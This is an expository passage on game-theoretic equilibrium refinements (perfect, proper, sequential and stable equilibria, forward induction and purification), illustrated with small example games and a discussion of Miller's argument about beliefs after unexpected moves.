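Equal trembles always lead to the lower edge of the range. Weighted logit leads to a fair coin toss if player 1 would still choose A, and otherwise to the lower edge. When the payoff from A is 3, the lower edge is 1/2, so both methods lead to a fair coin toss.

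Weighted logit can even lead to a weakly dominated strategy. Suppose player 2 gets 0 instead of 2 from Y after B. Y is now never better than X and is worse after C. Any tremble towards C makes X the only best reply, so x = 1 is the only perfect value. But λc still goes to zero, so the limit is again x = 1/2. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* that ordinary logit limits need not be normal-form perfect. They use a variant in which players respond to strategies that already contain trembles. As those trembles shrink, λ grows exponentially, so player 2's sensitivity to payoffs grows faster than the expected payoff difference between X and Y shrinks. All limits of this variant are normal-form perfect.

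McKelvey and Palfrey's version always leads to a sequential equilibrium, and for almost all payoffs it selects exactly one. In the modified game its limit is still x = 2/3, which is sequentially rational if player 2 is certain of B but isn't perfect.

### Where perfect and sequential equilibrium part

The modified game also shows how small the difference between perfect and sequential equilibrium is. When Y after B gives player 2 a payoff of 0, every x from 1/2 to 1 is part of a sequential equilibrium, because player 2 can be certain that player 1 picked B and is then indifferent. Perfection requires x = 1, because player 1 always picks C with some positive probability before the limit.

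The two definitions differ only when the payoff from Y after B is exactly 0. If it is 0.001, player 2 is indifferent when B is a thousand times as likely as C, and we can choose trembles with exactly this ratio, so the whole range is both sequential and perfect. If it is −0.001, X is strictly better at both nodes, and both definitions require x = 1.

Kreps and Wilson showed that a strategy profile is a sequential equilibrium if and only if it is a limit of equilibria of games with trembles and slightly changed payoffs. Trembling-hand perfection allows the trembles but keeps the payoffs fixed. The two concepts therefore differ only where an arbitrarily small change in payoffs supports an equilibrium that the original payoffs do not.

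According to Luo and colleagues, Kreps and Wilson proved that, for almost all payoffs, almost all sequential equilibria are perfect. In 1994 Lawrence Blume and William Zame strengthened this result, proving that the sets of sequential and perfect equilibria are identical for almost all payoffs. Their proof uses the fact that polynomial equations and inequalities define both sets. As payoffs vary, such sets can change abruptly only on a lower-dimensional set of payoffs.

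Pimienta and Shen (2010), in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, extended the result to quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme introduced in 1984. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for mistakes by others but ignore mistakes they may make themselves later in the game. For almost all payoffs, the perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria of a game tree are the same.

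The exceptions concern admissibility, the requirement that nobody use a weakly dominated strategy. In one of van Damme's examples, player 1 either keeps a simple task or hands it to player 2. Player 1 gets 1 if whoever has the task does it correctly, and 0 otherwise. If player 1 errs with probability e₁ and player 2 with probability e₂, player 1 expects 1 − e₁ from keeping the task and 1 − e₂ from handing it over. When e₁ is larger, player 1 does better by handing it over, so that choice is extensive-form perfect. But the plan "keep the task and do it correctly" always yields 1, so it weakly dominates handing the task over. Quasi-perfect equilibrium requires player 1 to keep the task.

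If keeping the task raised player 1's payoff by 0.01, both definitions would require player 1 to keep it, and if keeping it lowered that payoff by 0.01, both would require player 1 to hand it over. They disagree only when there is an exact tie. Such ties do occur, for instance in votes, so the fact that the definitions agree for almost all payoffs doesn't settle which is better.

The mathematician Jean-François Mertens preferred quasi-perfection and remarked on the "irony of terminology" that made it sound inferior. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, object that it allows a player to risk a mistake for no gain. Suppose a player can take a payoff of 1 immediately, or go on to a second decision where the right move gives 1 and the wrong one gives 0. Going on is quasi-perfect because the player ignores the chance of choosing wrongly at the second decision.

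They propose that players should consider their own future mistakes but treat them as infinitely less likely than other players' mistakes. The player in this example then takes the 1 immediately, and player 1 in van Damme's example keeps the task. The resulting equilibria always exist and are always quasi-perfect, but not always extensive-form perfect. Blume and Meier give a game in which no strategy profile is both quasi-perfect and extensive-form perfect. In every extensive-form perfect equilibrium of that game, at least one player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

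This equivalence does not extend to proper equilibrium. Luo and colleagues note that for whole ranges of payoffs, some perfect equilibria are not proper. The three-option game is an example, since small changes in its payoffs move the supporting range and the point 2/3 slightly but don't make them equal.

### Mistakes over whole plans

Trembles over moves and trembles over plans can lead to different outcomes even without a tie. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, shows this with a short game that goes back to a 1992 paper by Reny. Two players alternate, and each can take, which ends the game, or pass:

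- Player 1 takes immediately (D1): 2, 2
- Player 1 passes and player 2 takes (D2): 1, 1
- Both pass and player 1 then takes (D1′): 0, 0
- Player 1 passes again: 3, 3

Backward induction leads to 3 for both. At the last node player 1 prefers 3 to 0, so player 2 passes, and so does player 1 at the start. But D1 is also a Nash equilibrium outcome. If player 2 would take (D2) with probability d, passing twice is worth d + 3(1 − d) to player 1. This is no more than the 2 from D1 exactly when d is at least 1/2, so the supporting range for D2 is [1/2, 1].

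D1 doesn't survive when players can tremble at each move. Player 1 may have passed by mistake at the start, but that doesn't make a second mistake at the last node more likely. Player 2 expects almost 3 from passing and only 1 from taking, so Player 2 passes.

In Dilmé's construction, player 1 trembles over whole plans, playing "pass, then take" by mistake with probability 1/n and each other unintended plan with probability 1/n². If play reaches player 2, player 1 is following "pass, then take" with probability n/(n + 1). Player 2's expected payoff from passing is then only 3/(n + 1), so for n above 2 player 2 prefers to take, and taking first is optimal for player 1. As n grows, the equilibria converge to D1, which is therefore normal-form perfect although it isn't subgame perfect.

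Other trembles preserve the rest of the range. If "pass, then take" is exactly twice as likely a mistake as "pass, then pass", passing and taking both give player 2 an expected payoff of 1. Every d from 1/2 to 1 is then part of a normal-form perfect equilibrium. Properness rules out all these values of d. Unless player 2 is certain to take, "pass, then take" pays player 1 less than passing twice, so properness requires it to be a much rarer mistake, and player 2 should therefore pass.

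The two kinds of tremble explain the same unexpected move differently. If mistakes happen one move at a time, a player who passes has slipped once and will choose sensibly from then on. If mistakes concern whole plans, there is a small chance that the player was irrational from the beginning, and passing is evidence of that irrationality. Dilmé models this possibility as a chance event before the game that makes each player either rational or a "behavioural type" that follows some fixed strategy.

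Reny's weakly sequential equilibrium reaches the same outcomes without trembles over plans. It keeps the consistent beliefs of sequential equilibrium but requires optimal choices only at information sets that the player's own strategy does not rule out. In the take-or-pass game, player 1 rules out the last node by taking at the start, so player 1's strategy may prescribe D1′ there, although 3 is available. Player 2's strategy does not rule out player 2's node, so player 2 must choose optimally there. Given that player 1 would take at the end, player 2 does best by taking immediately.

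Dilmé defines a sequential equilibrium in mixed strategies as a limit of equilibria of games with trembles over plans and slightly changed payoffs, and proves that it produces the same outcomes as Reny's concept. For almost all payoffs, it also coincides with normal-form perfect equilibrium. Every outcome of an ordinary sequential equilibrium is also an outcome of Dilmé's concept. The converse holds if no player moves more than once on any path, because nobody can then rule out one of their own later information sets. This is the case in the three-option game and Selten's horse, so the weaker requirement adds no outcomes there.

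### Small uncertainty about payoffs

Mixed strategies can also arise without mistakes or coin tosses. Van Damme notes that it is hard to see why players would randomise just to keep others in equilibrium, when they could pick any of their best replies. In 1973 Harsanyi proposed that players always have a little private information about their own payoffs. For almost every value of that information, a player strictly prefers one action, but the choice looks random to others because they can't observe the information.

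For example, suppose two players each choose between "tough" and "weak". A tough player gets 1 against a weak opponent and 0 against a tough one, while a weak player always gets u, a number between 0 and 1. If the other player is tough with probability s, being tough gives an expected payoff of 1 − s, so in the mixed equilibrium s = 1 − u. If a small private amount is added to each player's payoff from being weak, players with a high value are weak and those with a low value are tough. Van Damme shows that as these amounts shrink, the probability of meeting a tough opponent converges to 1 − u, even though neither player randomises.

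Harsanyi's result applies to payoff tables in which each cell can have its own shock. In the tree of the three-option game, the two cells for A share a shock, so player 2 is still indifferent when player 1 picks A. Player 2 has a preference only because there is a small chance that player 1's payoffs make B or C attractive. Dilmé lets the shocks at the endings occasionally be large enough to make any given strategy dominant, so play reaches every information set with positive probability. An equilibrium is purifiable if it is a limit of equilibria of such games as the uncertainty vanishes.

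Dilmé proves that an equilibrium of a tree is purifiable if and only if it is a sequential equilibrium in mixed strategies, which allows every x from 1/2 to 1 in the three-option game. The distribution of player 1's unusual payoffs must make C about twice as common as B, and x is then the proportion of possible player 2s who prefer X. The distribution of player 2's small payoff differences determines x, just as the choice of trembles determined the mistakes in Selten's definition.

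In the take-or-pass game, D1 is purifiable because player 2 may have good reason to expect a player 1 who passes at the start to take at the last node. Most of those who pass may be unusual player 1s who value the ending after D1′ highly. Purifying D1 requires enough uncertainty about what players want, but no irrational players. Dilmé also cites work by Bhaskar and Stinchcombe on trees in which players see all earlier moves. If each player moves at most once on any path, only the backward-induction equilibrium is purifiable for almost all payoffs. If someone moves more than once, equilibria that are not subgame perfect can be purifiable too.

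### Computing the refinements

A player's number of complete plans can grow exponentially with the size of the tree, and the usual method ranks them all by payoff, so properness looks very hard to compute. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, avoid this ranking and prove that computing a normal-form proper equilibrium of a tree is in the same complexity class as computing a Nash equilibrium, which had been an open problem for almost two decades. Checking whether a given strategy profile is proper is NP-hard even with two players, so verifying a proposed answer can be harder than producing one. Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, represent strategies by the sequences of moves in the tree, whose number grows only linearly,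 and follow a smooth path from an easily solved game to a proper equilibrium of the original. For two-player zero-sum trees, where one player's gain is the other's loss, polynomial-time algorithms already existed for sequential, quasi-perfect, normal-form proper and both kinds of perfect equilibrium. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, added one for properness applied separately at each information set. The algorithm calculates the probabilities at each information set before letting the trembles vanish. At an unreached set, the probability of arriving and the probability of arriving and then making a particular move both go to zero, but their ratio converges to that move's probability in the off-path mixture.

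## Reading a deviation as deliberate: forward induction and strategic stability

Perfect and proper equilibrium treat an unexpected move as a mistake. Player 2 could instead assume that player 1 made the move on purpose and ask what player 1 hoped to gain. Game theorists call this forward induction, because player 2 draws conclusions about later play from earlier moves. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the approach makes sense if such moves are "deliberate attempts to influence opponents' play".

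### What player 1 could have hoped for

In the three-option game, A strictly dominates B, so player 1 would not deliberately choose B over A. But C gives player 1 a payoff of 6 if player 2 replies Y. If player 2 learns that player 1 did not choose A, player 2 should infer that player 1 chose C and reply X, so x = 1. Since 1 is in the supporting range [1/2, 1], A is still player 1's best choice and the outcome survives forward induction.

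In the outside-option game, player 1 gets 2 from Out and at most 1 from entering and picking R, but gets 3 from entering and picking L if player 2 replies l. Player 2 should therefore infer L from entry and reply l. Player 1 can foresee this, and so enters. Out is optimal only if player 2 replies r with probability at least 1/3, and that probability is now zero. Forward induction thus rules out the whole range of probabilities that support Out, and the Out outcome with it, whereas in the three-option game it picks one point of the range.

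Player 2 doesn't have to be certain of the inference in either game, since a probability below 1/3 on B or above 3/4 on L is enough.

Player 1 benefits from the inference in only one of the two games. A player 1 who enters and picks L wants player 2 to work this out and reply l, which makes the plan succeed. But if player 2 works out that player 1 picked C, player 2 replies X, which cuts player 1's payoff from 6 to 0. Player 1 would therefore pick C deliberately only if they wrongly expected Y.

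Proper equilibrium gives x = 2/3 instead of 1 because it measures a deviation by how much player 1 loses against player 2's actual strategy, and if player 2 always replies X, player 1 loses less by playing B than by playing C. Forward induction is based on what each move could have earned against some other reply, and on that measure only C makes sense. Player 2 has to decide whether player 1 is more likely to have slipped or to have misjudged how player 2 would reply.

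### Which type had more to gain

Forward induction is most useful in signalling games, in which a sender with private information, called the sender's type, chooses a message and a receiver sees it and replies. In one such game, Beer and Quiche, the sender gets 1 for having the preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight. Both types order beer in equilibrium only if f, the probability of a fight after quiche, is at least 1/2, because otherwise the weak type would switch to quiche.

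In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed several restrictions on the receiver's beliefs in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). The simplest, the intuitive criterion, tests a sequential equilibrium outcome against a message that nobody sends in that equilibrium. It excludes each type that would get less from sending the message than from the equilibrium under every reply that is optimal for the receiver given some belief. Unless this excludes every type, the outcome passes only if it is still a sequential equilibrium outcome when the receiver gives the excluded types probability zero after that message.

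When both types order beer, the strong type gets 3 and could get at most 2 from quiche, so we rule it out as the type that deviates. The weak type gets 2 from beer and could get 3 from quiche. The receiver must therefore believe that anyone ordering quiche is weak, and fights for certain. This narrows f from the range [1/2, 1] to f = 1, and the outcome survives.

The outcome in which both types order quiche is an equilibrium outcome only if the receiver would fight after beer with probability at least 1/2. But the weak type gets 3 in this outcome and could get at most 2 from beer, so the receiver must believe that anyone ordering beer is strong, and so doesn't fight. The strong type then gets 3 from beer and switches. This rules out every probability in the range, so the outcome fails.

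Under D1, another of Cho and Kreps's criteria, we can discard a type even if it might gain from the message. We do so if some other type would strictly gain from every reply, pure or mixed, that leaves the first type at least as well off as in equilibrium.

The intuitive criterion and D1 differ if quiche is worth 1.5 to the strong type and beer is still worth 1. If both types order beer, the strong type now gains from switching when f is below 1/4, and the weak type still gains when f is below 1/2. The intuitive criterion therefore discards neither type, and the whole range [1/2, 1] remains. But the strong type does at least as well by switching only when f is at most 1/4, and the weak type then gets at least 2.5 instead of 2. D1 therefore discards the strong type, and the receiver must fight for certain.

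The weak type's condition sets the lower end of the range, since the strong type's condition requires only that f be at least 1/4. D1 makes the receiver suspect the type whose condition is harder to satisfy, however small the difference. If the weak type gained by deviating for f below 0.26 and the strong type for f below 0.25, the receiver would still have to be certain of facing the weak type. Proper equilibrium has the same weakness when it makes a slightly worse mistake infinitely less likely.

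With more than two replies, the sets of tempting replies may overlap without either containing the other. *Sequentially Stable Outcomes* (Dilmé 2024) gives an example with two equally likely types, each of whom can send a free or a costly message. The receiver then names a number between 0 and 1, and does best by naming one close to the probability of type 1. Before subtracting any message cost, type 0 gets 1 if the number is at least 1/3, and type 1 gets 1 if it is between 1/4 and 3/4.

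In one equilibrium outcome, both types send the costly message and the receiver names 1/2. Naming 0.3 after the free message would satisfy only type 1, and naming 0.9 would satisfy only type 0, so D1 eliminates neither type.

Dilmé rules out this outcome with trembles that make type 1 far more likely than type 0 to send the free message by mistake. If type 0 never sent the free message on purpose, the receiver would respond to it by naming 1, and type 0 would switch to it. To keep type 0 indifferent, the receiver has to mix between numbers just below and just above 1/3. But type 1 gets a payoff of 1 from all of these numbers and avoids the cost of the other message, so type 1 switches to the free message.

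### Sets that survive every tremble

A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium has to be robust to only one sequence of vanishing trembles. In 1981 Akira Okada defined strictly perfect equilibrium, which has to be robust to every such sequence. The three-option game has no strictly perfect equilibrium, because x tends to 1/2 if B's tremble is more than half of C's and to 1 if it is less.

Kohlberg and Mertens therefore applied the requirement to sets of Nash equilibria. They call a set stable if it is closed (it contains its own limit points), if every game with small enough trembles over plans has an equilibrium close to some member of the set, and if no smaller closed set within it meets that second condition.

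The stable set of the three-option game consists of two points, A with x = 1/2 and A with x = 1. We need the first for trembles that make B relatively likely and the second for trembles that make B relatively rare. When B's tremble is exactly half of C's, every x in the range works, including these two, so we need no others.

The outcome in which both types order beer gives the same two numbers. If the weak type is more than nine times as likely as the strong type to order quiche by mistake, the receiver thinks a quiche order probably comes from the weak type, and fights. If the ratio is below nine, mistakes alone would not make the receiver fight, so the weak type sometimes orders quiche on purpose. It does this only if quiche and beer give it the same payoff, which requires f = 1/2. The outcome therefore survives all trembles, as Dilmé shows, although the receiver's reply to quiche depends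 on them.

The outside-option game has no stable set in which player 1 stays out. If player 1 enters by mistake and picks L more than three times as often as R, player 2 prefers l. That would change only if player 1 also picked R on purpose, which player 1 never does because R pays at most 1 and Out pays 2. Player 2 therefore plays l, L pays more than Out, and player 1 enters.

If Out gave player 1 a payoff of 0.9 instead of 2, it would survive. L gives 3(1 − q) and R gives q, so staying out is optimal for any q from 0.7 to 0.9. If mistakes towards L are too common, player 1 can offset them by deliberately choosing R some of the time at q = 0.9, where R and Out give the same payoff. If mistakes towards R are too common, player 1 can do the same with L at q = 0.7. The stable set with Out then consists of the two ends of the range, q = 0.7 and q = 0.9. Forward induction removed Out in the original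 game because R could never give as much as Out. Here R can give up to 1, which is more than 0.9, so player 2 has no reason to rule it out.

Stability also gives some support to restrictions on beliefs in signalling games. Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, introduced another such restriction, divine equilibrium, and proved that no stable component contains a sequential equilibrium that violates it. They also found that the stable component is usually smaller than the set of divine equilibria. Cho and Sobel (1990) preferred a related restriction to full stability because they found it easier to understand and use. They relied on stability only to prove that an equilibrium meeting the restriction exists.

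### Why one mixture cannot meet every requirement

Kohlberg and Mertens also wanted the solution to depend only on the players' real options, however we draw the tree. When we split player 1's decision into "A or not A" and then "B or C", subgame perfection required x to be 2/3. We can change this value by adding an option that gives player 1 nothing new.

Suppose that, after "not A", player 1 can pick B, C or a fair coin toss between A and B. If the coin selects A, the game ends with the usual payoffs. Otherwise player 2 replies without knowing which option player 1 picked. Player 1 could always have tossed such a coin privately, so the game is equivalent to the original. The coin toss gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2.5, which is more than B gives, so player 1 never picks B in the subgame. In any equilibrium of the subgame, player 1 mixes the coin toss with C, so C must also give 2.5.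 This requires 6(1 − x) = 2.5, or x = 7/12. Player 1 therefore expects 2.5 from the subgame, which is less than A gives, and still picks A at the start.

Other lotteries give other values:

| Lottery added after "not A" | The only subgame-perfect x |
|---|---|
| A or B, with equal probability | 7/12 |
| None | 2/3 |
| A or C, with equal probability | 5/6 |
| A with probability 4/5, C with probability 1/5 | 1 |

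The last lottery gives player 1 a payoff of 2.4 if player 2 replies X and 3.6 if player 2 replies Y. Both are more than B's payoff of 2, so player 1 doesn't pick B in the subgame. Player 2 moves only after C, so player 2 replies X. Here ordinary backward induction gives the same answer as forward induction.

The same method removes Out from the outside-option game. We give player 1 an extra choice after entry, a lottery that gives the payoffs of Out with probability 3/4 and plays L with probability 1/4. Player 1 gets 2.25 from the lottery if player 2 replies l and 1.5 if player 2 replies r, which is more than R gives in either case. Once R is removed, player 2's better reply is l. Player 1 then gets 3 from L, and so enters.

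In *On Forward Induction*, Govindan and Wilson proved a general version of this result for two-player games. If a set of equilibria includes a proper equilibrium of every equivalent game, it satisfies forward induction. By this they mean that the set still includes a proper equilibrium after we delete the plans that are not best replies to any equilibrium in it.

For any x with 1/2 < x ≤ 1, we can choose the lottery's probabilities so that x is the only subgame-perfect value in that version of the three-option game. A solution that is the same for every version and always contains a subgame-perfect equilibrium must therefore contain all of these values. If the solution is also a closed set, it must contain 1/2 as well, which makes it the whole supporting range.

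Kohlberg and Mertens's two-point set does not meet this requirement, because it omits 2/3, the only subgame-perfect value in the two-step tree without a lottery. The omission does not affect the outcome here, since player 1 picks A either way, but it can in other games. Dilmé cites van Damme's example of a game in which a stable set has a single outcome that differs from the outcome of the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

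Mertens later replaced minimality with a connectedness condition and strengthened the robustness requirement, so that every stable set contains a proper equilibrium. Govindan and Wilson note that in two-player games, Mertens's stable sets are the connected components of perfect equilibria. In the three-option game, every x from 1/2 to 1 is perfect, so Mertens's stable set is again the whole range.

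### Selecting the outcome alone

Dilmé leaves off-path probabilities out of the solution. An outcome is sequentially stable if, for every sequence of vanishing trembles over individual moves, there are strategies in the perturbed games whose outcomes converge to it. These strategies need only be nearly optimal at each information set, but the permitted shortfall must also go to zero. The strategies may differ from one sequence of trembles to another, so player 2 can reply with x near 1/2 for some trembles and near 1 for others while A remains the outcome.

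Allowing small departures from optimality ensures that every finite game has a sequentially stable outcome. Stable sets with a single outcome are guaranteed to exist only for almost all payoffs, and Dilmé points out that economic models often have special payoffs, for example when sending a message has no direct effect on payoffs. Every sequentially stable outcome results from a sequential equilibrium. In signalling games it also passes the intuitive criterion and D1, and for almost all payoffs the sequentially stable outcomes are exactly those stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense. In Beer and Quiche, only the outcome in which both types order beer is sequentially stable.

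Sequential stability has the disadvantage that it can depend on how we draw the tree. In the outside-option game, suppose player 1 first chooses between Out and In, and then between L and R. If player 1 enters by mistake, player 2 can still expect R, because R is a best reply to r from there on. This holds for all trembles, so Out is sequentially stable. If player 1 instead chooses between Out, L and R in one move, and L is a much more likely mistake than R, player 2 must expect L. Govindan and Wilson note that Out is then not sequentially stable.

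If both players choose complete plans at the same time, Out becomes sequentially stable again. Player 2 no longer learns whether player 1 entered, so when entry is very unlikely, choosing r barely lowers player 2's expected payoff. Dilmé notes that the concept excludes no Nash outcomes in such simultaneous games.

### Deriving stability from axioms

Govindan and Wilson propose three axioms that a solution should satisfy and ask what it must then select. They define a solution as a closed and connected set of Nash equilibria. The first axiom requires each solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium of every tree with the given payoff table. The second and third require the solutions to stay the same when we add irrelevant dominated strategies or irrelevant players.

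It is hard to say when a dominated strategy is irrelevant. Kohlberg and Mertens give an example in which player 1 has only one plan and player 2 gets 2 from either Left or Right. Now add a strictly dominated plan for player 1, against which player 2 gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right. Player 1 will never use it, but Left now weakly dominates Right. Adding a different dominated plan instead would make Right weakly dominate Left. A solution that excludes weakly dominated strategies therefore can't be the same in both enlarged games.

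Govindan and Wilson respond by restricting which added strategies count as irrelevant. The other players must rank their own strategies the same way against the new strategy as against some mixture of the old ones, at least when the new strategy is played with low probability.

B does not meet this condition in the three-option game, because player 2 prefers Y against B but not against any mixture of A and C. The axiom therefore allows the solution to change when we add B, and the set of perfect equilibria does change. Although player 1 would never choose B, adding it changes what player 2 can reasonably believe after player 1 passes up A.

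Govindan and Wilson prove that stability, in Mertens's sense, satisfies all three axioms. For almost all payoffs, every solution selected by any other concept that satisfies them contains a stable set, so its outcome is stable. If we require solutions to ignore a wider class of dominated strategies and added players, the solutions for almost all payoffs are components with a nonzero index. They prefer stability because such components can include equilibria in weakly dominated strategies.

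They can't say whether a full theory would need exactly these axioms, but the Beer and Quiche game shows why they required more than backward induction and invariance to adding duplicate strategies. We can treat the weak and strong types as two separate players, only one of whom gets to move. Nothing then links the probability that the weak player orders beer by mistake to the probability that the strong player does. The receiver may therefore still attribute a beer order to the weak player, so the two requirements alone do not exclude the outcome in which both order quiche.

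## Whether an unreached mixture should be specified at all

Depending on the refinement, player 2's reply in the three-option game should be x = 1/2, x = 2/3, x = 1, or anything from 1/2 to 1. Miller argued that the game has no solution, because player 2 cannot form a reasonable belief about a move that player 1 should never have made.

### Miller's argument

Miller begins with an argument for A that is also used in forward induction. Player 1 never picks the dominated option B, so if player 2 got to move, player 2 would infer that player 1 had picked C and reply X. Player 1 foresees this and picks A.

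But this argument also implies that player 1 never picks C. If player 2 gets to move, player 1 has done something the argument rules out, so the argument must contain a mistake. Miller holds that player 2 can't keep the conclusion about B and drop the one about C just because the proof about B is shorter.

Player 2 also can't just call player 1 irrational, because although picking B is irrational against any reply, picking C is irrational only if player 1 expects Y less than half the time. What player 1 should expect depends on what player 2 would believe if they got to move, which is the belief we are trying to find. Miller considered this a general problem, since many solutions in game theory depend on the reply of a player who never moves.

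One reader thought this proved too much and pointed to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose one player moves first and the other sees the move. The first player should defect, so the second never has to respond to cooperation. By Miller's reasoning, the response to cooperation is then undefined, and so is the first player's best move.

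This objection works against the general claim but not the three-option game. The second player in the prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting after either move, so they don't need a theory of why the first player cooperated. Miller's difficulty arises only when the best reply depends on which unexpected move the other player made, or on what that player will do next.

### Does player 2 need a belief?

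Several readers replied that A with X is a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, whatever player 2 would believe. This refutes the literal claim that the game has no equilibrium.

Miller answered that an equilibrium can be unreasonable. Suppose two players each choose one of two options, and each gets 1 if both choose the second, but nothing otherwise. Both choosing the first is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the first option is weakly dominated in this game, whereas player 2 has no weakly dominated reply in the three-option game. Still, the table shows only that X would support A, not why player 1 should expect X when Y is just as good for player 2 as long as player 1 picks A.

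Miller also changed some payoffs to show that player 2 can't ignore option A:

- A: 3, 0
- B, then X: 2, 10,000
- B, then Y: 2, 2
- C, then X: 0, 1
- C, then Y: 4, 4

Without A, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 picks B and player 2 replies X. With A available, player 2 can reason that nobody would pick B, infer C and reply Y. Player 1 then picks C, which gives 4, more than A gives, so player 2 gets to move, as the inference predicts. In the original game, the same inference leads player 1 to pick A, so player 2 gets to move only if player 1 has not done what the inference predicts. Even in the new game, the table allows equilibria in which player 1 picks A, because player 2 would reply X with probability at least 1/4.

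### Do mistakes answer the argument?

Other readers supplied the missing belief by assuming that player 1 might play B or C by mistake. If the two mistakes are equally likely, then x = 1/2. Miller accepted this solution for a player who can't avoid such mistakes, but maintained that the game has no solution if player 1 can reduce the probability of B to zero.

The reader who first proposed the proper equilibrium, x = 2/3, later withdrew support for it. Player 2 is willing to mix only if C is exactly twice as likely as B. Accidents alone would produce that ratio only by coincidence, so player 1 must sometimes pick one of the two deliberately. It must be C, because player 1 would never deliberately pick B while A is available. Player 1 would deliberately pick C only if it is as good as A, which requires x = 1/2.

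This reasoning is sound if each accident has a fixed probability, as when someone presses the wrong button. It is weaker if people make costly mistakes less often, because the ratio then corrects itself. When C is more than twice as likely as B, player 2 picks X more often, which makes C a costlier mistake and so a less frequent one. Myerson's definition allows the ratio of two but doesn't describe this process.

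Another reader defended 2/3 by treating the choice between B and C as a separate game. The reply was that accidents make the two games different. A player 1 who plays "not A" by accident must still choose deliberately between B and C, whereas in Miller's game player 1 always has A as an option when choosing between them.

Another reader pointed out that assuming player 1 is irrational does not settle player 2's reply either. If player 1 picks at random, B and C are equally likely, and player 2 should reply Y. If player 1 instead assumes that player 2 picks at random, player 1 expects 3 from A or C and only 2 from B. If player 1 does not choose A, the move must then be C, and player 2 should reply X.

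These answers address a different question from Miller's, because his players are rational and know this about each other. They establish that A remains the outcome in many slightly different games.

Player 1 doesn't need to know player 2's exact reply, since A is optimal as long as X is at least as likely as Y. Forward induction gives player 1 a reason to expect X, because player 2 can abandon the assumption that player 1 forecasts correctly before abandoning the assumption that player 1 avoids dominated moves. A good reason for this ordering is that picking C takes only one wrong forecast, while no forecast makes B sensible. This reason doesn't depend on which proof is shorter, which is all Miller takes the ordering to rest on in rejecting it. The ordering is still an extra assumption, because player 1 may have moved by accident. Common knowledge of rationality therefore doesn't determine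 x, but it doesn't follow that the game has no solution.

### A plan, a frequency or an opinion

If x is player 2's plan, someone has to choose it. One reader imagined each player submitting a computer program. Player 2's program receives as input only whether player 1's program printed A, and it must contain an instruction for each case. All Nash equilibria between such programs still give payoffs of 3 and 0. This gives x a clear meaning, but player 2 still has no reason to write 0.7 rather than 0.6 into the program.

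In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) discussed games in which players see all earlier moves. He saw no intuitive reason to randomise consciously when everyone who moves later will see the result. In the three-option game nobody moves after player 2, so randomising wouldn't hide player 2's choice from anyone.

We could instead read x as a long-run frequency, the share of player 2s who pick X when many pairs play the game. But if every player 1 picks A, no player 2 ever moves, so there is no frequency to measure. We could count the player 2s who would pick X if they had to move, as in Dilmé's model of small payoff differences, but we couldn't learn that number from records of play.

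The remaining possibility is that x describes player 1's uncertainty. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, assume that each player chooses a definite action and that a mixture represents the other players' opinion, or conjecture, about that action. They prove that, in a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures.

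Suppose player 1's conjecture gives some action of player 2 a positive probability. Player 1 knows that player 2 is rational and knows player 2's payoffs and conjecture, so that action must be a best response to player 2's conjecture. The same is true with the players swapped. Every action with positive probability in either conjecture is therefore a best response to the other conjecture, so the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

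This reading fits well with Rubinstein's view that a strategy includes the considerations behind a plan. He sees game theory as a study of the concepts people use to reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict what they do.

### The range as a condition on player 1's opinion

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 would pick X with probability 0.7, and player 2 is certain that player 1 will pick A. Player 1 expects 3 from A and 1.8 from C, so A is optimal. Player 2 expects 0 from both replies, so both are optimal. Neither player randomises. Player 2 may intend to pick Y, in which case C would give player 1 a payoff of 6, but player 1 doesn't know this and won't find out by picking A. The conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, although the actual choices, A and Y, do not.

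The supporting range [1/2, 1] is then a condition on what player 1 believes. It also no longer matters that player 2 is indifferent only at one exact belief. If player 1 doesn't know whether player 2's belief would favour X or Y, x can be the probability player 1 assigns to that belief favouring X.

Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem doesn't narrow the range or answer Miller's question. It applies to the payoff table, where player 2 chooses while still certain of A. In their framework, knowing something means giving it probability 1, so player 2 can "know" that player 1 will pick A and be wrong. The theorem doesn't cover what player 2 should believe after finding that out.

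With three or more players, two of them may disagree about what a third would do. In Selten's horse, suppose player 1 thinks that player 3 would pick R with probability 0.3, while player 2 puts it at 0.2. If players 1 and 2 both pick R, each gets 1. Player 1 expects 0.9 from deviating and player 2 expects 0.8, so neither wants to deviate. A Nash equilibrium has only one value of p3, the probability that player 3 picks R, so it can't represent both opinions, though the weaker concept of self-confirming equilibrium can. Aumann and Brandenburger exclude such disagreement by also assuming that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs, and that their conjectures are common knowledge.

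### Rosenthal's million dollars

Rosenthal also treats the other player's reply as a risk, much as if chance made the move. In his example, player 1 can take a sure sum or let player 2 decide. Player 2 can then give player 1 a million dollars and keep one dollar, or leave both with nothing. Rosenthal asked people what sure sum would make them indifferent. He described player 2 as a very sensible person who would stay anonymous, but the answers were always below a million.

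Someone who cares only about average winnings and is indifferent at $900,000 must think there is a 10 per cent chance that player 2 would refuse the dollar. The formula for the lowest probability of a threat gives the same number, 100,000/1,000,000, although player 2 hasn't threatened anyone. Taking the sure sum is also a Nash equilibrium choice if player 2 would certainly refuse, but Rosenthal objected that this equilibrium exists for any positive sum. It can't explain why people would take $900,000 but not $1.

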